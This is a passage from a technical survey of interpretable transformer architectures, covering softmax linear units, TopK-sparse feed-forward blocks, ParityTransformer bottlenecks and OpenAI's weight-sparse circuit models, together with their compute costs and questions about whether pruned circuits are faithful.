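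### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons at the AI company Anthropic more readable by changing a single function. Their ordinary transformers used GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. In the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

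where x₁ to xₙ are the weighted sums that the n neurons compute. The fraction is a neuron's share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. With four neurons, the function does the following:

| Before SoLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to give important features their own neurons.

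SoLU by itself made neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers then followed SoLU with LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size, and the loss in performance disappeared. In models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary one 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and training was less than 1% slower.

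To measure readability, three of the researchers looked at the passages that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. Evaluators saw only 60 neurons from each model, so that difference is about five neurons and could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

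### How LayerNorm let hidden features back in

The normalization step restored performance, apparently in part by undoing SoLU's effect. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks this to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). LayerNorm then subtracts the average, 0.19, and divides by the typical distance from the average, 0.25. Before any learned scaling, the result is (1, −1, 1, −1), the original pattern. Someone who inspects the four neurons right after SoLU sees two weak signals that look like noise, but the rest of the network receives the whole feature at full strength.

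A network can use this to keep two kinds of features. Features with their own neurons dominate when they are present, and features spread across neurons come through when the dominant ones are absent. One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the effect was large.

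SoLU therefore probably loses little performance for the same reason that it hides some features. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed superposition and recovered once superposition could return. Elhage and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons they could not understand before, especially in the first layer. But they warned that someone who inspected only the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that there were no other features.

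They also later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability. It covers only the strongest activations, and a design that makes those cleaner may leave the weaker ones as mixed as before.

### Keeping exactly K neurons

A stricter design sets weak activations to zero, so that they can't carry anything. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in the feed-forward blocks of small language models:

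output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

Here x is the vector that enters the block, and V_in and V_out are tables of weights. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each neuron has its own output vector, so the block's output is a weighted sum of at most K known vectors.

The researchers trained 35 models with five layers each on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The models covered every combination of seven widths and five limits on activity (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The width M is the number of neurons in a block divided by 256, the length of the residual stream's vector, and it ranged from 1 to 64. A simple formula fits the final losses fairly well:

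L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Both exponents are negative, so a model gets better with more neurons and with more of them active. The formula also gives the extra width that makes up for a stricter limit. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. To cancel this, the width must grow by a factor w for which

w^0.038 = 8^0.015, so w = 8^(0.015/0.038) = 8^0.395 ≈ 2.3

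This figure is uncertain. With the exponents at opposite ends of their 95% intervals, the factor could range from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the model with M = 32 and K = 8, but that model reached 1.466. Because loss falls so slowly with width, this error of less than 2% corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in width.

The factor of 2.3 also compares one sparse model with another, and the comparison with an ordinary model is less favourable. The model with M = 32 and K = 8, which the researchers used for all their later tests, has 8,192 neurons in each block. An ordinary model with M = 4, or 1,024 neurons per block, reached the same loss, so the sparse model needed eight times the width. It also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Even if it then skips the zeros, each block does about four times as many multiplications per token as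 an ordinary block. Korznikov and colleagues expect expert routing, which runs only selected groups of neurons, to avoid most of this extra computation in larger models, but their own models don't use it.

### How readable the sparse neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues scored readability with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model described each neuron based on the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the average score over 100 random neurons.

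| Model | Neurons per block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The ordinary model of equal width scored far below the sparse one, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than more neurons. This test is harder than the one for SoLU because a description has to predict new cases, including passages on which the neuron does not activate. It still favours strong activations, since the researchers picked active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron responded.

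The score measures whether a person could say when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does for the model. To learn what neurons do, the researchers looked for circuits. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. They ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and built up a group until it preserved at least 95% of the original probability with every other neuron set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to a character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat". When the researchers instead removed only these 11, the probability fell to a fifth of the original.

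They repeated this with 15 other prompts. In all but one of the 16 cases, they found a sufficient set of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Some of these sets were incomplete explanations. For a sentence ending in "looked in the mirror", three neurons were enough to produce the prediction, but removing them left about 90% of the probability intact. The model evidently had other ways to reach the same word, which an inspector who stopped at the three neurons would have missed.

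Because the researchers know which vectors the model adds up, they can also use it to test post-hoc tools. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one block and made its task easier by giving it the correct number of features and the correct K. The autoencoder reconstructed the outputs fairly accurately, but its closest match to each true vector scored only 0.465 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. A transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input, scored 0.709. These results support the concern that post-hoc features may not be the ones a model computes with.

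In another experiment, an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate the sparse block. A typical neuron in the imitation drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One mixed tokens for body parts, verbs that follow "they" and expressions of time. Earlier demonstrations of superposition had mostly used artificial features, but these were learned from real text. However, Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories has little room for abstract reasoning or world knowledge, so the results don't show that neurons for these would be equally readable.

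### A bottleneck before every feed-forward block

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) used larger models and ordinary web text. Their ParityTransformer keeps normal feed-forward blocks but puts a sparse bottleneck layer in front of each one. The bottleneck approximates the block's input as a sum of 48 features from a dictionary of 34,816. The block receives only that sum, whereas Steerling's output layer also receives what the features leave out.

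Dictionaries of this size take a lot of memory and computing time. The version with 1.3 billion parameters has 24 layers, and each would need tens of millions of stored numbers. A chip would also have to load a rare feature's whole direction from memory to use it perhaps once in a batch of text. Mack and colleagues built a conventional version with stored directions, which had 4.5 billion parameters and took 3.15 times as long per token as an ordinary model. To avoid this, they calculate each direction from the feature's index number whenever the model needs it.

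### Computing a direction from its index

Each coordinate of the direction has a fixed list of bits in the binary form of the index. The coordinate's sign depends on the parity of those bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd. It is positive if the number is even and negative if it is odd. Every coordinate has magnitude 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

Here is an invented example with four-bit indexes, numbered from the left, and four coordinates, which therefore have a size of ½:

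| Coordinate | Bits to check | Feature 1011 | Feature 0110 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st, 3rd | 1, 1: even, +½ | 0, 1: odd, −½ | −¼ |
| 2 | 2nd, 3rd | 0, 1: odd, −½ | 1, 1: even, +½ | −¼ |
| 3 | 1st, 4th | 1, 1: even, +½ | 0, 0: even, +½ | +¼ |
| 4 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1, 0, 1: even, +½ | 0, 1, 1: even, +½ | +¼ |

The products add up to zero, so the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere with each other. Two features have the same sign on a coordinate when their indexes differ in an even number of the bits on that coordinate's list. With well-chosen lists, any two features have the same sign on about half the coordinates, so the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel.

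Four dimensions are too few for this to work with all 16 possible indexes, and some of those pairs overlap completely. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has 2,048 coordinates, which leave much more room. Mack and colleagues took their lists from the theory of error-correcting codes, following a suggestion from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They proved that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.045, where 1 means identical. The lists take up less than six kilobytes.

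Mack and colleagues don't choose meanings for these directions before training. They assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because the rest of the network can learn to place useful features along them. As with a sparse autoencoder, people still have to label the features after training, but here the features are part of the model's computation.

The model also compares its input with only part of the dictionary. The first 2,048 features are the coordinates of the input, so the model can read off their scores. It keeps the 16 strongest, each of which has 256 of the other 32,768 features attached to it. The model scores only these attached features, at most 4,096 in all, and keeps the best 32. A feature attached to none of the 16 cannot be selected, however well it fits. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features fell out of use during training. Mack and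 colleagues prevented this by judging each feature's score against its own usual range.

### What the ParityTransformer costs

Mack and colleagues report both factors of the compute multiple, tokens and time per token, for two sizes of model:

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens for an ordinary model with about the same loss | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
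| Token multiple | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Time-per-token multiple | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Compute multiple | 13.8 | 8.2 |

They summarize the increase in compute as "8-14×" for the larger model, but the two ends of that range match the two model sizes, so the figure should be about 8 for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one. Both are far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for models with almost all weights set to zero. An eightfold increase is still large for a company whose largest training runs already use most of its chips.

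The estimate of 8.2 could be off in either direction. The ordinary model stopped at a loss slightly above the ParityTransformer's, so the multiple looks too high. The model description *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in_20B* lists another ordinary model that reached a slightly lower loss than the ParityTransformer after 3.8 billion tokens. Using that model as the comparison would make the token multiple 5.3 and the compute multiple 6.4.

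Mark Henry, one of the researchers, published an even lower token multiple of 3.7, using a separate ordinary model, *vanilla-large-20B*. This figure is too favourable to the ParityTransformer because it compares a finished model with an unfinished one. Training programs usually take smaller steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss considerably. The ParityTransformer had completed its run, but Henry's ordinary model passed the ParityTransformer's loss after 5.4 billion of its planned 20 billion tokens, while it was still taking large steps.

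In the same run, after 20 billion tokens each, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.54 and the ParityTransformer 2.80. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 7.9% and 6.1% for the correct token. By the rough conversion in the opening section, this 10% gap in loss is equivalent to a nearly sevenfold difference in compute, which fits the researchers' own estimate.

The figure of 8.2 may also be too low, because three billion tokens is very little text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The small ordinary model, which Henry trained on 20 billion tokens and describes in *vanilla-small-20B*, used about as much compute and reached nearly the same loss, 2.85 compared with 2.83. An ordinary model of intermediate size would probably have reached a lower loss with that compute, so the ParityTransformer's multiple against the best ordinary model may be higher, unless a different size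 would also help the ParityTransformer.

Mack and colleagues ran most of their readability tests on a variant of the larger model with two extra training losses, which encourage features to be more selective and the sum of features to match the original input. The variant's language loss was about 1.2% higher, a gap that would take roughly a quarter more compute to close. A compute multiple of about 10 is therefore a better estimate for this variant.

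The multiple was lower for the larger model on all of these measurements. If it kept falling, a very large ParityTransformer might be affordable. But this trend is based on only two model sizes, and the larger model cost about $640 to train, many orders of magnitude less than a leading company spends on a model. Most of the extra cost is for training. The trained model runs the same number of weights as an ordinary one, plus the bottlenecks.

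### How it compares with sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model with similar loss. On sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can predict a known property of a text, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802 and two types of autoencoder scored 0.786 and 0.769. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead.

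The ParityTransformer scored 0.796 when a language model had to describe its features and predict their activations from the descriptions, lower than the autoencoders' 0.859 and 0.891. A person would therefore find more of its features hard to describe. The autoencoders' lead is weak evidence that an ordinary model uses their features, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights score nearly as high on this kind of test. The ParityTransformer's small lead on sparse probing is also weak evidence, because random baselines can do well there too.

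Tests that change the features are more informative. In one, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that", after which it prefers "she", and a matching prompt about an engineer, after which it prefers "he". They then edited one, two or four features in the first prompt to bring it closer to the second, and checked whether the preference flipped. They did the same for tasks that involved choosing the right name or a later year. On all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders. The year task had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run, so its result is the least certain.

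The researchers could also steer the ParityTransformer's text towards a chosen subject with less damage to its fluency than in the ordinary model. They think this is because each later bottleneck discards the unnatural parts of a change. They used the method that worked best for each type of model, editing many layers of the ParityTransformer but only one of the ordinary model.

### What remains unread

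All three designs leave attention unchanged. To predict that Jack will look for something to eat, a model must use attention to carry information from "hungry" to the end of the sentence. Korznikov and colleagues' circuit identifies neurons that respond to hunger and neurons that promote "eat", but it doesn't explain how the attention block selects the information it carries between them. This limitation also shows in Mack and colleagues' editing tests, where the ParityTransformer had its smallest advantage over autoencoders on the name task, which depends mostly on attention.

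Mack and colleagues tried putting their bottleneck before attention as well. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret. They suspect that a feed-forward block naturally breaks down into many rarely used parts, while researchers don't yet understand what the natural parts of attention are.

Attention also gives hidden features a way around the ParityTransformer's bottleneck. The bottleneck restricts what a feed-forward block reads but removes nothing from the residual stream, so a feature that isn't selected is still there. The next attention block can read it and copy it to other positions, and the output layer can use it to choose a token. LayerNorm similarly let features that seemed to have gone affect the output in the SoLU models. Mack and colleagues are right that a feed-forward block can't act on anything outside the sparse code, but this isn't true of the whole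 model. Their tests don't measure how much of a prediction depends on features outside the code.

The 48 features also describe only the input to a feed-forward block. The neurons inside the block are as dense as in an ordinary transformer, so an inspector can see which features the block received but not how it combined them. In the Sparse Transformer, the neurons inside the block are the part an inspector can read.

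The number of neurons is a separate obstacle. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a model the size of GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and that people would not understand the model as a whole even if teams of contractors labelled every one. Sparsity reduces the number to examine for a single token to a few dozen neurons or features per layer. But a question about everything a model might do, such as whether it would ever deceive a user, still involves every neuron or feature in the model.

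## OpenAI's transformers with almost all weights set to zero

When only a few neurons are active, an inspector has fewer to examine, but each one may still connect to thousands of others. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They could trace some circuits completely, down to single neurons and weights. But the models need far more compute to reach a given capability than even the ParityTransformer.

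### Training with few connections

The models have much the same architecture as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and OpenAI trained them on Python code. Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the training program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target. A weight set to zero can return, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight the program would otherwise keep.

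The same rule applies to biases and to the vectors that represent tokens. Gao and colleagues also keep only the strongest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. One table stays dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. A person can read this table directly, and it stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

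A neuron in a sparse model can read only a few of the residual stream's individual numbers, or channels. Spreading a feature over many channels would use too many connections, so training tends to put it in one or a few channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

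### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string (a piece of text in quotation marks) with the same type of mark that opened it. In another, it has to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it has to predict from a file's name whether the program will open the file for reading or writing.

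For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could do it. A node is a neuron, one of the numbers inside an attention block, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find the circuit, a pruning program gives every node a switch. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. The program keeps the weights fixed and trains the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes that are on. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

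Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depends on those nodes.

### Closing a string

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the researchers worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They had picked circuits that looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

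Part of it lies in an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block. At each position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by the key of every position so far, and positions with larger products get a larger share of its attention. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

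The circuit works as follows:

1. The token that opens the string writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double quotation marks.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block read these channels. One is positive for either type of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later attention block uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is the same at every position.
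4. The head's output at the last token is therefore positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, and it raises the score of the matching mark.

Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The product of query and key is then 8 at the opening mark and 0 at the others. The head divides its attention among the tokens in proportion to e raised to each product. The opening mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 10), or 99.7%, so the head copies the mark's type almost perfectly.

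Some of this explanation also holds outside the task. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value on all kinds of code, the model's loss rose by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. But this circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to the two neurons and the head's channels. The other 32 connect to the rest of the model, which may use the neurons and channels for other purposes.

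### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. Some channels detect opening brackets. An attention head attends evenly to all tokens so far, so its output is the average detector value, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. A later head compares this average with a fixed score and favours two brackets when the average is high enough.

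An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Here is an invented example in which the cut-off is 0.15:

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| List inside a list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Single list after a comment with a stray bracket | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |
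| Longer list inside a list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | one bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two mistakes, then produced both in the complete model, with every node switched on. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a single list twice, and a very long inner list made it leave out a bracket. These successful predictions are the best evidence that the circuit describes what the model does, because pruning had not used these cases. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, which suggests that a readable model can reveal weaknesses in ordinary ones.

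The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the string circuit. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and adjusted two values to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They found only a partial explanation for the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its type, and another uses the name to find that place later.

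### What the zeros cost

The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. By the rough conversion in the opening section, a sparse model's loss would be about 26% higher than that of a dense model with the same budget if the multiple is 100, and about 41% higher if it is 1,000, although the conversion is less reliable for multiples this large.

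Much of the extra computing time these models need comes from the design of chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. The dense units aren't suited to nonzero weights in scattered positions, so a program can either multiply all the zeros at full speed or skip them at roughly a sixteenth of that speed, with extra delays for fetching scattered numbers. Gao and colleagues found that skipping was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The H100 also has a mode for weights with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it can at most double the speed.

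Skipping zeros helps less during training. Choosing which weights to keep requires calculating an update for every weight, including those now at zero, so the program computes a dense table of gradients. Its update rule also stores running averages for every weight. During training, many neurons stop activating on any input, and the computation used on these dead neurons is wasted. The program avoids leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

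Better software could close part of this gap. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports speedups of more than 20% from new code for models with sparse activations, which is useful but small compared with a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues don't think special chips would close the gap either, because a chip that can connect any number to any other needs space for wiring, which leaves less for arithmetic. They therefore think it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way, and hope instead to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3.

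### More zeros, same number of connections

Making a model sparser without changing its size raises its loss and shrinks its circuits. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed can lower the loss and shrink the circuits at the same time. A larger model has more places to put each connection, so the same number of nonzero weights can express more. Doubling the number of places adds roughly one yes-or-no choice for every nonzero weight. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to read.

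But this improvement takes a lot of memory and compute, because existing chips still have to store and multiply most of the added zeros. Gao and colleagues also report that keeping circuits readable is still a challenge in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, since it lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. The team's circuits for harder tasks also contain nodes with several functions, so some superposition remains even with very few connections.

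### Whether the circuits are faithful

Pruning might produce a circuit that does the task in a way the full model never uses, because it searches a huge number of possible circuits for one that gives the right answers. In a model with 1,000 nodes, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 of them. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to find good settings for the search.

Drori replicated the work in February 2026 and found evidence of this. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) summarize the finding by saying that the circuits are small and interpretable but can be unfaithful. Turner and Wu had mentored Drori on the replication, which was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

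Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense ones on two tasks that required choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

In the pronoun task, the correct answer is normally "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" and "when", a nonsensical pattern that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the normal task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a faithful method should not have found such a circuit.

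Some parts also changed their role when the rest of the model was turned off. One node in a pruned circuit detected questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. An attention head in the full model attended to the earlier name, while the pruned version spread its attention evenly and relied on values that were large only at names.

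Drori then ran pruning 100 times on a task with two names of opposite genders, where the pronoun had to match the first name. A circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that used only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such cases, so it can't have been using the shortcut alone.

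LayerNorm is one reason pruning can produce misleadingly small circuits. With most nodes off, the residual stream is smaller, so LayerNorm scales up what remains, and a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori held the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger, but in one model they generalized less well.

These results may overstate the problem in OpenAI's circuits. Drori set the inactive nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues kept them at their averages. When Drori used averages instead, the pronoun circuits had about 100 nodes and may have been more faithful. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. The successful predictions about brackets support the view that pruning is at fault, since Gao and colleagues tested them without pruning. The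 sixteenfold difference in circuit size is less certain, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a method that finds only faithful circuits.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that they found much harder to meet. Under this standard, a researcher should be able to replace the value of any supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on real text, not just its average, without harming the result.

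It is also hard to tell whether two models have the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs, with between 0% and 90% of the weights set to zero. Circuits in dense and sparse models overlapped little when they compared groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The overlap was high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but mainly because of how their program broke ties, and it fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

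Their circuits were not arbitrary, however. Some nodes appeared in the circuit for a proof that combines two rules but not in the circuit for either rule alone. Switching off these nodes in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs and left accuracy on single-rule proofs mostly intact.

### Testing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not use pruning. They set one nonzero weight at a time in the feed-forward blocks to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to describe the places where the weight matters.

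A good description of where a weight matters has to pass two checks, both based on how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. Restoring the weight only where the description applies must eliminate at least 75% of that increase. Restoring it only everywhere else must leave at least 75% of the increase in place. The researchers also rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text. One weight in OpenAI's model matters almost entirely at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

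The table shows the share of weights whose descriptions still worked on new text. The stricter test requires a reliably good average over ten more samples.

| Model | New text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories, whereas OpenAI's model was trained on Python, whose fixed keywords may be easier to describe than ordinary English. Sparsity about doubled the share of interpretable weights in Drori's models on the first test and increased it more than sixfold on the stricter one. The dense models' results depended much more on which sample of text the researchers used.

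Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Some have almost no effect on the loss, so there is little to describe. Others may respond to things that the short programs couldn't express, such as whether a word refers to a person. The percentages also varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description also covers only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not what the model does with it.

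Drori's sparse model combines a sparse core with a dense output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this recovers some of the capability lost in fully sparse training. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so an inspector can still calculate what each channel contributes to a token's score, as in Steerling-8B. But each channel affects the scores of thousands of tokens, which makes its meaning harder to summarize.

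### Explaining dense models with sparse ones

Even if sparse models are too inefficient to use, they might help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, which translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Every attention block and every feed-forward block has a bridge before it, made up of an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

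Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids of the two models for matching the dense model's predictions. In a hybrid, one model runs up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. This is meant to make the two models do corresponding work in corresponding layers, not just give the same answers.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to its value for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

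A dense model with a bridge is not inspectable by design, because people interpret it through a second network. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's channels. A circuit in the sparse model might therefore differ from how the dense model does the same task, just as an autoencoder's features may differ from the ones a model uses. Training on hybrids makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves one important behaviour, such as deception.

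In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each table of weights in a finished dense model as the product of two sparse tables, so they don't need to train a separate sparse model. Each intermediate value in this product depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. When they replaced all 48 tables in the attention and feed-forward blocks of the smallest GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. Briefly training the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights.

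The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training. This comparison excludes GPT-2's original training, which a developer who already has a dense model wouldn't have to repeat. The converted blocks have about 32% as many weights as the original blocks, so the result is far denser than OpenAI's sparsest models. The brief training also changed the model, so its circuits may no longer match the original GPT-2's.

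Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't seem to simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes an image transformer whose circuits had slightly more nodes after deletion than before, when both sets of circuits had to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well.

Work by Turner and colleagues suggests one reason a dense model's weights are hard to read. They studied an ordinary one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the direct effect of every token and feature on every other, about 331 million connections in all. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. The researchers call such connections interference weights. They arise because so many features share the residual stream. Other parts of the model usually outweigh their effect.

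Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million connections. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample improved the model's predictions, at least slightly. Removing interference would therefore not produce a network as simple as OpenAI's. Turner and colleagues think researchers first need to find better units than the features they used.

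Ordinary neurons may be better units of analysis than most researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a dense model matched verbs to their subjects. Their method requires no extra training compute. If it also works for more complex behaviour, developers will have less reason to use 100 times as much compute to train a sparse model. But each neuron in a dense model still has thousands of connections, so knowing which 100 neurons matter explains much less than the complete diagram of 12 nodes and 9 edges that Gao and colleagues could draw.

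## Modular designs: expert layers and separated streams

Setting most of a model's weights to zero makes training take far more compute, but another kind of sparsity, the mixture of experts, reduces the compute needed. This design splits a feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted it for efficiency, so if it also makes neurons easier to interpret, that benefit requires no extra compute.

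### How an expert layer works

For a token with vector x, a layer with N experts computes

output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + … + g_N × E_N(x)

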